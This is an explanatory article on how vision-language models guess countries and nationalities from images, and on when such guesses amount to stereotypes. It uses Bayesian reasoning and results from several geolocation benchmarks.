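# How multimodal models use visual stereotypes to infer countries and nationalities

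## How a picture becomes a guess about a country, and when the guess is a stereotype

Multimodal models are AI systems that handle both images and text. People use them to produce pictures, describe them and answer questions about them. One common question is where a photograph was taken, and researchers call the task of estimating this from the visible content alone geolocation. A road sign or a famous building can make it easy. A deserted asphalt street lined with low buildings, with no lettering and no landmark, is harder to place because many countries have streets like it. A model that names one country has to rely on cues, meaning anything visible that may bear on the answer, such as the road surface, the state of the walls or the absence of people.

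Current models do well at geolocation overall. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 of them in an offline copy of Google Street View, where the models could turn, zoom and move along the road. The five models that were best at naming places correctly answered 81.5 to 88.9 percent of questions about the country and 27.3 to 45.5 percent of questions about the street. The researchers left out starting views with a famous landmark, but every location had some regional indicator nearby, such as a street sign or the language of a shopfront. The deserted street has no such indicator. When every cue is weak, the answer depends on how much weight the model gives to each, and stereotyping roughly means giving a cue the wrong weight.

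### From pixels to the name of a country

A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a text prompt, and either answers in text or scores how well a text fits the image. Most such models first pass the image through an image encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers the rest of the model can use. The best-known encoder comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together to match each image with its text.

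Each training step uses a batch of N image-caption pairs; for CLIP, N was 32,768. The encoders turn every image and every caption into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and the program computes how similar each image is to each caption. Training then adjusts the encoders so that the similarity of the N true pairs goes up and the similarity of all the false pairings goes down. This is the contrastive objective. For image *i*, training minimises

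$$
L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}
$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, and $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss is small when the true caption scores far above every other caption in the batch. A mirror-image term compares each caption with all the images, and training averages the two.

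CLIP's training objective does not include geography, but Radford and colleagues found that the model learned geolocation anyway. It can do so because captions name places. If captions that name a certain country often accompany pictures of dirt roads, then moving the vector for dirt roads closer to the vector for that country lowers the loss. To get a guess from CLIP, a user writes one caption per country ("a photo taken in Peru", "a photo taken in Poland") and picks the one that scores highest for the image.

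*CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a well-trained model's scaled score for an image and a text tracks the logarithm of P(text | image) / P(text), a ratio that measures how much more probable the text becomes once the image is known. The score also includes a constant that depends only on the image, but this cancels when one compares two captions for the same image. The comparison therefore estimates how many times more common such an image is under one country's captions than under the other's. This estimate describes captioned images on the web and may not match what one would see on the streets of the two countries, since it also reflects what people choose to photograph and what they write in the captions.

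A model that answers in sentences also needs a language model. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) built a family of such models from scratch, using the usual sequence of steps. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 256 small square patches. The encoder turns the patches into vectors, which enter the language model ahead of any text. The language model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training penalises only errors in the text, so the model learns whatever about the image helps it predict the accompanying words. If the prompt asks for a country, the model produces a name to which it assigns a high probability, given the patches, the wording of the question and what it has learned about which country names tend to appear in such contexts.

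Brown and colleagues note that most multimodal models still start from a pretrained image encoder, but some recent ones train the encoder together with the language model, and others drop it and feed image patches directly into the language model. In their tests, an encoder trained jointly from scratch did as well as a pretrained one with the same total computing budget. Associations between scenery and countries could also form during joint training, so removing CLIP would not by itself remove them.

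However, models can use different kinds of information from the patches. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) shuffled the patches of an image and measured what a model could still use. Shuffling preserves colours and textures but destroys the arrangement of the patches, which a model needs to read text. Their small models without an encoder were using colour and texture after the first billion tokens of training but learned to use arrangement only slowly. Large public models of this type, such as Google's Gemma 4 12B, have learned to use both. The study used captions, charts and documents rather than street scenes. The difference may still matter for street scenes, because a model needs arrangement to read a street sign but not to detect red soil or grey concrete.

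Models that generate text can also list reasons for their guesses. In *Charting New Territories*, Roberts, Lüddecke and colleagues asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model, which country a picture came from, and told it to give an educated guess of a specific country if it was not certain. In one sample answer, the model listed what looked like eucalyptus trees, a well-kept road, an English-style road sign and a hint of driving on the left, and concluded that the country was Australia. Each of these cues occurs in several countries, and the conclusion rests on their combination. Only changing the image can show whether the listed cues actually led to the answer.

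A text-to-image model works in the opposite direction, producing a picture from a written prompt such as "a street in Peru". The prompt names the country, and the model fills in the road surface, the buildings and any people.

### Place, nationality, culture and ethnicity

"Which country is this?" can be a question about at least four things: where the photograph was taken, the nationality of the people in it, their culture, or their ethnicity. Nationality is a legal tie to a state, and a person may have two nationalities or none. Culture includes language, dress, food, religion and custom, which cross borders easily and vary considerably within them. Ethnicity is membership of a group that shares descent or a sense of common origin. A model has access only to how a face looks, not to this membership, and people who look alike may identify with quite different groups.

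People photographed in a country are not necessarily its citizens. A woman crossing a road in Lisbon may be a Brazilian student or a tourist from Osaka. Appearance is also an unreliable guide to where a photograph was taken, because a person who looks East Asian to an observer may be on a street in Toronto.

Researchers often conflate a country with the demography or ethnicity of its people. *Beyond Words* (2025), a study of cultural values in multimodal models, includes a prompt that asks the model to guess an image's country from its "best guess about the demography", which turns a question about a place into a question about a population. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) is an audit of a large training set. To collect examples of people whom observers would assign to a given race or ethnicity, its researchers searched captions for country names and ethnic terms, had three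 vision-language models label each person, and kept an image only if all three agreed with the caption. For example, a person whose caption contained the word "India" stayed in the collection only if every model chose "South Asian". The paper acknowledges the limits of such categories and uses the term "perceived race" throughout. But the procedure removes people in India who do not look as the models expect, so the resulting collection makes the link between country and appearance look stronger than it is.

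In *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) matched photographs of faces with captions of the form "A person from China". For each of six racial or ethnic groups, they listed up to ten populous countries where the group is common and counted how often each country's caption scored highest. BLIP-2, a vision-language model from 2023, matched 67 percent of White faces to the United States and 80 percent of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo. These figures show that the model concentrated its guesses on one country for each of these two groups. The list for Black faces also included the United States, Brazil and Nigeria, which has roughly twice the population of the Democratic Republic of Congo, and no real distribution of people would place four in five of the faces in just one of the ten countries. The figures are not error rates, however, because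 "from" may refer to residence, citizenship or ancestry, none of which can be determined from a face.

The person in a picture can also affect a model's guess about where it was taken. *GeoBiaset* (2026) found this with a benchmark that changes only the person in a scene.

### What an empty street is worth as evidence

How far should the emptiness of a street move a guess? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and its simplest form uses odds. For two countries A and B,

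$$
\frac{P(A \mid \text{cue})}{P(B \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid A)}{P(\text{cue} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}
$$

The last fraction is the ratio of the base rates, or how common photographs from A are relative to those from B before one looks at the image. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more common the cue is in A than in B. Multiplying the two gives the odds after seeing the cue.

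The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the street must be in country A or B, A is a quarter as likely as B beforehand, and empty streets are twice as common in A as in B. If the street is empty, the odds of A to B become 2 × 1/4, or 1 to 2. This raises the chance of A from 20 percent to 33 percent, but B remains the better guess. A model that treats empty streets as ten times as common in A gets odds of 10 × 1/4, or 5 to 2, so it puts the chance of A at 71 percent and answers A.

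| Case | Odds of A to B beforehand | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies | 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Cue exaggerated | 1 to 4 | 10 | 5 to 2 | 71% |
| Base rate of A too high | 1 to 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Cue exaggerated, base rate of A too low | 1 to 20 | 10 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

An exaggerated likelihood ratio is the error closest to what people usually mean by a stereotype. The model correctly treats empty streets as evidence for country A, which does have more of them, but gives that evidence too much weight.

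A guess can also go wrong when the model applies base rates from its training data to pictures from a different population. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined three widely used collections of images and captions and found that the number of captions per country correlates strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). African countries appeared in 3.8 percent of captions and South American countries in 1.8 percent. A model that writes its answers has learned which country names tend to follow which pictures, so its guesses also reflect how often each name appeared in training. When Roberts and colleagues tested models on 100 pictures, each from a different country, the open model LLaVA-1.5 named the United States so often that it scored badly. The prompts in *Beyond Words* include the reminder "Country can not always be United States", which suggests that its researchers had seen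 the same problem. Choosing the highest-scoring caption in CLIP has a different weakness, because if the scores were perfect likelihood ratios, the choice would ignore base rates and treat Iceland and India as equally likely from the start.

Base rates can still be legitimate evidence. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) used the same multiplication to identify an unknown object at a known location. They multiplied a model's probabilities for what a photograph shows by an estimate of how likely each label is at that location. This raised a specialised classifier's accuracy from 60.2 to 73.5 percent on one collection of species photographs. On everyday photographs, whose contents depend less on location, accuracy rose from 50.1 to 51.2 percent. A base rate helps when it describes the population the picture comes from. For a holiday snapshot, it should reflect where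 people go on holiday, and for a test with one picture per country, it should give every country the same probability.

In the last row of the table, the exaggerated cue and the low base rate cancel out, and the model ends at 33 percent, the correct figure. These errors are therefore hard to detect, because a model can give a correct answer, or even have the correct level of confidence, while still relying on a stereotype. To see the exaggeration, an experimenter has to change only the cue, for example by emptying a busy street in the picture.

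The remaining error is inferring a person's nationality from their location without enough evidence. Suppose one distant passer-by does appear on the street, and that citizens of A make up 90 percent of pedestrians in A and 1 percent in B. If there is a 33 percent chance that the street is in A, there is about a 31 percent chance that the passer-by is a citizen of A. A sign proving that the street is in A would raise that chance to only 90 percent, and it would be lower outside a tourist hotel. A model that goes from "this looks like A" to "this person is from A" skips this calculation. It makes a further error if it infers the passer-by's income or way of life from the street's emptiness or cracked plaster, which are not direct evidence of either.

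A guess about place, nationality or culture is stereotype-driven when the model gives a cue more weight than the cue's real frequencies justify, or applies it to people for whom it is irrelevant. A borrowed base rate alone is a different kind of distortion, since it would favour the same countries whatever the picture showed, but it often determines which stereotype the model applies.

### Stereotypes as exaggerated differences

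Why would anyone, or any model, turn a ratio of two into a ratio of ten? An account from economics and psychology offers a mechanism. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, start from the observation that people describe a group by what sets it apart and not by what is usual in it. A type *t* is representative of a group *G*, compared with a reference group −*G*, if it scores high on the ratio

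$$
\frac{P(t \mid G)}{P(t \mid -G)}
$$

Representative types come to mind first, and people then overestimate how common they are. One example is the belief that Florida residents are elderly. Only about 17 percent are over 65, and the largest age group is 19 to 44, as in the United States as a whole. But Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of people over 65. Similarly, about 10 percent of Irish people have red hair, a small share but a large one compared with elsewhere. Stereotypes of this kind contain what psychologists call a kernel of truth, because they exaggerate a real difference.

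One version of the model multiplies the true share of each type of street by its representativeness ratio, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. In an invented case that fits the earlier example, 40 percent of streets are empty in A and 20 percent in B. The ratio for A is 2 for empty streets and 0.75 for busy ones, so the believed share of empty streets in A is 64 percent. For B, with A as the reference group, the believed share is just under 9 percent. Someone who holds both beliefs will think empty streets are about 7.5 times as common in A as in B, when they are only twice as common. The error in this comparison is large because the model overestimates the share in A and underestimates it in B.

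On this account, stereotypes also depend on which countries are compared. If A were compared with a country C whose streets are even emptier, A would count as lively, and the same photograph would be evidence against A. The distortion matters most when groups are similar. If two countries have the same common types of street in the same order of frequency, then the most representative street in at least one of them is not the most common one.

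Bordalo and colleagues' formula concerns P(type | group), the probability of each type in a known group, whereas geolocation requires P(group | type). These probabilities differ sharply for the Irish, who are such a small part of humanity that a red-haired person chosen at random from the whole world is very unlikely to be Irish. The ratio in the formula is still the right one for a geolocator to use, because it is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. The geolocator errs when it uses an inflated value of the ratio or leaves out the base rate. A text-to-image model's task matches the original formula, because the prompt names the group and the model has to supply a typical member.

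There is evidence from text that language models exaggerate in this way. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to place the American parties on political issues and compared the answers with Democrats' and Republicans' survey answers about themselves. People guessing a party's position overshot its true average by 0.44 times the real gap between the parties, while the six models overshot by 0.59 to 1.66 times the gap, with wide variation between issues. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar when models predicted how members of social groups would interpret things. A classifier could often tell the groups apart from the models' predictions with more than 90 percent accuracy, far higher than it achieved with human answers.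 These are older models, and party politics is very different from street scenes, but the results make it reasonable to look for similar exaggeration when models interpret images.

### Imperfect cues and accurate stereotypes

One objection is that geolocation has to use imperfect cues, because pictures rarely contain perfect ones. Mao and colleagues observe that precise answers usually require combining many cues that are each ambiguous alone. A model barred from using road surfaces and building styles could not place pictures from most of the planet. Some stereotypes are also true. Bordalo and colleagues mention that the Dutch are tall, and they report that studies often find beliefs about race and gender roughly accurate, while beliefs about age and politics tend more towards exaggeration. They quote the psychologist David Schneider's summary that "some stereotypes held by some people for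 some groups are sometimes accurate". On this view, if A really has more empty streets, a model should be free to use that fact.

A model should use an association that matches real frequencies, even one that many people would call a stereotype. Under the definition above, it is acceptable for a model to raise its probability for country A from 20 to 33 percent on seeing an empty street. Raising it to 71 percent is a mistake, because the association supports a likelihood ratio only as large as the real frequencies imply. The association also doesn't supply a base rate, which has to come from the population of pictures in question. Nor does it justify inferring a person's nationality, since the Dutch may be tall, but a tall man on a street in Utrecht is not necessarily a Dutch citizen.

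Under Bayes' rule, a model can multiply the likelihood ratios of separate cues only if the cues are independent within each country. Emptiness and peeling paint, for example, may both occur because a village has lost its young people. If each is twice as common in A and they always occur together, the pair is still only twice as common in A, and the chance of A stays at 33 percent. A model that counts them separately multiplies by four and gets 50 percent. It can therefore exaggerate the likelihood ratio even when every reason it lists is sound. *ERGeoBench* (2026), another geolocation benchmark, instructs models to require several independent cues before assigning high confidence and to state at least one source of uncertainty. It also forbids the answer "unknown" and requires a best guess at every step.

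A model that must name a country can name the likeliest one on thin evidence without stereotyping, provided it reports how thin the evidence is. Scoring rules can blur this difference between a forced guess and a confident one. In GeoGuesser Bench, models were free to answer "I do not know", and they did so before running out of steps in 19 percent of attempts at championship rounds, although any guess on those rounds would have scored above zero. A benchmark that gives every guess some points rewards the use of weak cues and does not penalise misplaced confidence in them.

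The objection does show that a charge of stereotyping requires a lot of evidence. We can call a ratio of ten exaggerated only if we know that the real ratio is lower, such as two. Censuses and surveys cover age and hair colour, but no statistical office publishes the share of its country's streets that are empty at a given hour. To measure how common deserted streets, dirt roads and worn façades are, someone has to count them in photographs from known places, taken at comparable times and in comparable neighbourhoods.

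## Street View photographs: which streets are assigned to which countries

Google Street View has photographs of ordinary streets with recorded coordinates, so researchers can ask a model where a photograph was taken and check its answer. Several teams have done this to find out which countries' streets models place correctly, and which countries they assign the misplaced ones to. Neither result alone is enough to show a stereotype.

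### Accuracy gaps and skewed mistakes

Let *T* be the true country of a photograph and *G* the model's guess. The model's accuracy on country A is

$$
P(G = A \mid T = A)
$$

and an accuracy gap is a difference in this number between countries or groups of countries. A skew concerns the mistakes. It appears in

$$
P(G = B \mid T = A,\ G \neq A)
$$

which is the share of country A's misplaced photographs that the model assigns to country B.

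Suppose two models each place 60 of 100 photographs from Mozambique correctly. The first spreads the remaining 40 over Tanzania, Malawi, Zambia and a dozen more countries, while the second assigns all 40 to India. The models have the same accuracy, but only the second model's errors are strongly skewed towards one country.

Low accuracy can have many causes, such as too few training pictures from a country, neighbouring countries that look alike, or photographs with few clues to location. A skew towards India has at least two possible causes. The model may default to "India" whenever its confidence is low, which is a base-rate error, or it may predict "India" because the road is unpaved, which could be a stereotype. Researchers can distinguish these by taking the misplaced photographs from a single country and checking whether those with unpaved roads are assigned to India more often than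 those with paved roads. Comparing only mistakes helps because photographs of unpaved roads may be harder to place, which would make the default answer more common among them.

A skew also affects accuracy. A model that answers "India" when in doubt will get many Indian photographs right for no good reason.

### Richer cities are easier to place

In *AI Sees Your Location—But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called FairLocator from 1,200 Street View images of 111 cities in 43 countries. They collected ten images per city, from random points near its centre and at random angles. Half the images come from ten large cities in each of six countries (Australia, Brazil, India, Nigeria, Russia and the United States). The other half come from 60 of the world's most populous cities, with at most two per country.

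The researchers tested four models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and two smaller open models, LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-v1.6-13B. They prompted each model to work through eleven criteria and then name a continent, country, city and street. The criteria were latitude and longitude, the position of the sun, vegetation, natural scenery, buildings, licence plates, road directions, flags, language, shops and pedestrians. The list mixes strong evidence, such as language, with cues that many countries share, such as buildings. It also includes pedestrians, although Google blurs their faces. If a model answered "unknown", the program queried it again, up to five times.

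For the 60 populous cities, the researchers compared "developed" with "developing" cities.

| Model | Country correct, developed | Country correct, developing | City correct, developed | City correct, developing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 77.8% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.3% | 81.7% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 73.2% | 53.6% | 39.7% | 33.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 32.5% | 15.8% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
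| Average | 71.1% | 57.2% | 48.8% | 41.7% |

The gap of 12.5 percentage points in the paper's abstract is for LLaVA, the weakest model, when naming the city. On average, the gap is about 7 points for the city and 14 points for the country.

Twenty of the 60 cities counted as developed because they were in the top 50 of a world ranking by number of millionaires. The ranking doesn't adjust for population, so a huge city with a rich minority can qualify while a small, evenly prosperous one does not. The category therefore reflects size, and probably fame, as well as wealth. Size seems to matter more than wealth. Models named the city correctly for 52.4 percent of images from cities with over 10 million people and 38.5 percent of images from the rest, a gap about twice as large as the one between developed and other cities. Isolating the effect of wealth would require comparing rich and poor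 cities of similar size.

*GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more conventional definition of development, the UN Trade and Development classification. Its benchmark lets a model move through Street View from 1,200 starting points in 100 cities. The model can turn, tilt the camera, move forward or return to the start, and must reach a final answer within eight actions. The paper tested six models: GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout, and Geo-R1 7B, a small model with special training in geography. GPT-5 Mini named the right country in 81.2 percent of rounds and Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest scorer, in 52.4 percent. Six human volunteers, none of them expert players, averaged 36.6 percent.

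The paper is inconsistent about whether accuracy is higher in developed or developing places. One chart subtracts the developing figure from the developed one and shows large negative values for several models, which would mean higher accuracy in developing places, but the text describes them as an advantage for developed places. In a separate analysis that resamples whole cities to estimate uncertainty, country accuracy was 2.5 to 7.4 points higher in developed cities, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the six models. The average distance error was 627 to 1,194 km smaller in developed cities, and this difference was significant for every model.

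A few very large errors can raise an average distance considerably. Only 13 of the 1,200 starting points are in Melanesia and Polynesia, but they account for about an eighth of GPT-5 Mini's overall average error of 900 km. Its average error was over 11,000 km in Melanesia and over 8,000 km in Polynesia. Almost any wrong answer for a South Pacific island is far from it, whatever the reason for the mistake.

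Fame matters here too. Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues sorted their cities into five tiers by annual visitors, and all five cities in the top tier are in developed countries. When they controlled for tier in a regression, development no longer had a significant effect for any model. They conclude that the gap between cities in developed and developing countries largely reflects the cities' tiers. Poor image quality does not explain the gap, because the Street View images from developing cities were just as sharp and slightly newer, with a median age of 2.5 years against 3.1. The models' unfamiliarity with some cities might explain it without any stereotype about poverty.

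### The pull of famous cities

FairLocator also measured which cities the models named most often. Only 30 of the 300 Nigerian images showed Lagos, but GPT-4o answered "Lagos" 131 times (43.7 percent), so at least 101 of those answers were wrong. It named the right country for 81.3 percent of the Nigerian images but the right city for only 22.0 percent. It never answered Nnewi or Uyo, two smaller Nigerian cities, while its common answers included Accra in Ghana and Freetown in Sierra Leone. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "São Paulo" for 60.3 percent of the Brazilian images. LLaVA often placed Australian streets in New York or other large American cities.

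Huang and colleagues summarise this concentration with normalised entropy,

$$
H = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 n}
$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that name city *i* and *n* is the number of different cities the model names. A value of 1 means an even spread, and lower values mean that a few cities dominate. GPT-4o scored 0.80 for the United States and 0.65 for Nigeria. The measure can understate a skew, because *n* counts only cities the model names. A model that gave just two answers for a whole country, equally often, would also score 1.

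Some of this preference for Lagos may be reasonable. Lagos is Nigeria's largest city, so it is a good first guess for a random photograph from Nigeria. The researchers used the same number of images from each of the ten cities, but the prompt did not include this information. Having to choose one city can also make a mild preference look extreme. Suppose a model gives Lagos a 15 percent chance for every featureless street and each of the nine other cities a little over 9 percent. If it always picks the most likely city, it will answer "Lagos" for all of these streets. Three of the four models ran at a setting that adds randomness to their answers, which may reduce this effect. Even so, the model's 131 answers of "Lagos" do not mean that it assigned Lagos a 43.7 percent probability.

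The same tendency appears within a single country, where national wealth cannot be the cause. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, tested ten models on KoreaGEO, a set of 1,080 South Korean street scenes. The scenes came in equal numbers from Seoul, regional centres such as Busan, satellite cities around the capital, and smaller towns and counties. The models mistook many mid-sized cities for Seoul, which the researchers call the "Seoul absorption effect". The models located 37.4 percent of urban scenes and 13.6 percent of rural ones to within 20 km.

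Wang and colleagues also report entropy, but do not normalise it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest value, 5.06 bits, equivalent to naming 33 cities equally often. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model from China, had the lowest, 1.91 bits, equivalent to fewer than four cities. The two models had similar accuracy within 100 km of the right place, 66.9 percent for Gemini and 61.4 percent for Qwen. Half of the test images came from Seoul and its satellite cities, so a model that always answers "Seoul" does well at that distance. Within 1 km, Gemini's accuracy was 15.9 percent and Qwen's was 0.8 percent.

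### Favourite countries and the form of the question

Models can also favour entire countries as answers. *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on Country211, a collection of 100 photographs from each of 211 countries and territories. The collection consists of pictures that people took and shared, so it includes interiors, landscapes, clothing and posters as well as streets. The models had to identify the country in one of three ways: naming it freely, choosing from a list that included neighbouring or culturally similar countries, or choosing from a list of the right answer and four random countries.

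| Region | Free answer | Similar options | Random options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central America | 11.1% | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Central Africa | 11.8% | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| South America | 20.4% | 70.9% | 68.7% |
| Western Europe | 30.9% | 57.9% | 77.5% |
| North America | 41.9% | 73.7% | 80.2% |
| South Asia | 49.1% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| All regions | 27.7% | 63.1% | 76.1% |

When models answered freely, their accuracy was about four times as high for South Asia as for Central Africa. When they chose between the correct country and four random alternatives, it was only a quarter higher. The gap would narrow somewhat in any case, because blind guessing among five options is right 20 percent of the time. But random options also usually exclude the countries that models name too often. In free answers, all models overused the United States, India and Brazil. With four alternatives drawn from 210, a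 photograph from Chad has less than a 2 percent chance of appearing with India as an option. Models that had misplaced most Central African pictures in free answers got about two thirds right with the random options. The pictures apparently contained usable information, but models answering freely often named an overused country anyway.

South Asia had the highest accuracy of any region, well above Western Europe, so a preference for rich countries can't explain this pattern. Frequent guesses of "India" probably raised South Asia's accuracy. Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that the countries guessed most often are overrepresented in training data or have more distinctive scenery, but they did not test either explanation.

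They also asked the multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. The language changed average accuracy by less than 2 percent. Asking in Spanish improved results for Spain but made almost no difference for Latin America, while asking in Portuguese improved results for Brazil and worsened them for Portugal. These questions came with a list of countries, so the language of a prompt may still affect which country a model defaults to when it answers freely.

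Apart from confusing neighbouring countries, the models assigned most misplaced Country211 pictures from Africa and rural South America to India, a pattern that looks more like a stereotype. If India were simply their default answer for doubtful pictures, they should assign misplaced European pictures to it as often. However, the researchers did not compare rural and urban pictures from the same country, so the role of rural scenery remains uncertain.

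### Modern streets and rural roads

FairLocator claims that models often assign modern urban scenes to developed countries, even when the scenes come from developing ones, and that they "frequently" assign suburban or rural views to developing countries. This is the claim closest to the everyday idea of a visual stereotype, but the paper only illustrates it with examples and does not count how many modern-looking or rural-looking images the models misplaced in each direction.

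The examples of modern streets fit this pattern. GPT-4o placed one urban scene from Cape Town in San Diego and another in Nice. LLaMA placed a clean, orderly street from Brasília in Sydney, and a high-rise view of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk in New York. But these mistakes could have other causes. Cape Town, San Diego and Nice are all coastal cities with mild winters and dry summers, so their plants and light may look similar. San Diego and New York are also among the cities models named most often for images from the United States, as Sydney is for images from Australia.

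The rural examples are weaker evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro placed a rural-looking scene from Moscow in Kharkiv, in Ukraine, and one from Madrid in Seville. The second mistake stays within Spain, so it cannot support a claim about rich and poor countries. A supplementary test used 50 images from five small American places, including Woodstock in Vermont and Galena in Illinois. Gemini identified the United States every time, although it almost never named the right town, so rural scenery alone did not lead it to choose a poorer country. However, the United States is a frequent answer and has distinctive roads, so a similar test in rural Portugal or Poland would be more informative.

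A test of Chinatowns also shows that other details can outweigh conspicuous cues that are strongly associated with another country. Huang and colleagues chose one Chinatown in each of six cities, where Chinese characters and red lanterns might have led models to guess China. GPT-4o named the right city for 90 percent of the images from Bangkok, 96.7 percent from Lima and all of those from New York and Sydney. Johannesburg was the hardest, at 56.7 percent. These districts are well known, so the models may have seen many pictures of them.

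To establish the claim about modern and rural streets, researchers would have to rate how modern each image looks without knowing its location, then compare the models' mistakes on modern-looking and rural-looking images from the same city. If models assigned Cape Town's modern streets to rich countries and its shabbier ones to poor countries, the city's fame could not explain the difference.

### Rich and poor homes

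An older experiment comes closer to such a comparison because it includes income data. In *Crossroads of Continents*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2024) used photographs from Dollar Street, a collection of household objects and scenes that records each family's monthly income. They showed 4,137 pictures from 63 countries to GPT-4V and asked which United Nations geographical region each came from, such as Western Africa or South America. The model got 36.3 percent right. The researchers then divided the pictures from each continent into four income groups.

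GPT-4V placed poorer homes more accurately than richer ones in Africa and Asia. In the Americas it did better with richer homes, and in Europe income made little difference. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos suggest that the model might associate Africa with poverty and America with wealth by default. If so, it would place poor African homes and rich American homes correctly more often because they fit those associations.

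Some pictures may also contain more clues to their location than others. A poorer household may have locally made walls, pots and furniture, while a richer one may own goods that look the same in Nairobi and Jakarta. A model could then place poorer homes more easily without relying on stereotypes. This would not explain the Americas, where the pattern reverses, unless poorer homes there are less distinctive than richer ones.

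The reversal may also result from how the researchers formed the income groups. They ranked incomes within each continent, so the richest group in the Americas probably contains many homes from the United States, and the poorest many from Latin America and the Caribbean. If GPT-4V was better at recognising the United States, it would appear better at recognising rich homes in the Americas. The same problem could affect Africa and Asia, where the countries in the top and bottom groups also differ. GPT-4V also declined many questions on policy grounds, and the researchers counted each refusal as a failure. If it refused more often for some kinds of picture, that would lower its measured accuracy on them.

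The result is therefore compatible with a stereotype but does not establish one. The wrong answers would be better evidence. A model that associates poverty with Africa should misplace poor Bolivian homes in Africa more often than rich Bolivian homes, and rich Kenyan homes in Europe or North America more often than poor Kenyan homes. Comparing homes within one country would remove the differences between countries, but richer homes might still contain fewer local details.

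### When the model can look further

A single photograph may not show the sign or licence plate that would identify the location. In GeoAgent, the model can explore the streets to look for it. Choosing its own actions reduced a model's average error by 466 to 1,079 km compared with a random walk through the same streets. The exception was Geo-R1, which failed to produce valid commands and almost never moved.

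Further exploration helped most when a model's first guess was near the right place. The first guess was a median of 847 km from the true location in rounds that ended with the correct city, compared with 2,341 km in rounds that ended with the wrong one. When the final answer was wrong, the extra steps had usually brought the guess little closer to the true location. Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, meaning that a model reads new evidence as support for its first guess.

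Confirmation bias would make visual stereotypes more serious. A model that guessed the wrong country from an empty road might then discount signs that could correct the guess. The two distances do not establish this, because streets that are hard to locate would produce the same pattern. A street with few useful cues leads to a poor first guess, and it may still offer few after eight steps. To separate the explanations, one could show a model the same revealing view twice, once after a wrong first guess and once with no earlier guess in its prompt.

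Removing the limit on actions did not solve the problem, so running out of actions cannot be the main reason for the failures. The researchers removed the limit for several models and, from the sixth action on, added a prompt to reconsider the evidence so far. Llama 4 Scout used three times as many actions, and its average error rose from 1,779 to 3,137 km. GPT-5 Mini used twice as many, and its error rose from 900 km to more than 1,100 km. Gemma 3 used about as many actions as before and improved slightly.

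### Features that several countries share

Another way to look for stereotypes is to read models' written explanations. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compares these with 800 explanations from three expert players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people locate Street View scenes. The experts, who included the 2025 world champion, explained 500 scenes.

One common error in the weaker explanations was "geographic misattribution", in which the model identifies a real feature that occurs in several countries but treats it as proof of just one. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a white roadside post with a tall orange reflector in a scene from the Czech Republic, called it the standard German design and gave Germany as the location. An expert, by contrast, wrote that one kind of short post with a black cap occurs in Austria and the countries of the former Yugoslavia, then used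 other features to choose among them.

Misattribution is an extreme case of an exaggerated likelihood ratio, because a post that is about as common in both countries should hardly affect the choice between them. A belief about reflectors is not a social stereotype, but the error has the same form as a belief that deserted streets or cracked walls belong to one country. Talreja and colleagues found this kind of error while looking through low-scoring explanations and did not count how often it occurs, so its overall frequency is unknown.

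The words models used in GeoAgent suggest that shared features cause similar trouble in Southeast Asia. The models often mentioned "tropical vegetation", "weathered infrastructure" and "motorcycle traffic". Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues consider these descriptions correct but say that the models often drew the wrong conclusion from them. The models misidentified 23 percent of Thai locations as Vietnamese and 18 percent of Vietnamese locations as Thai. Weathered concrete may help narrow a scene down to a warm, wet region, but it does little to separate two neighbours that both have it. The models also confused the two countries in both directions, so they don't seem to simply assign the shabbier streets to the poorer country.

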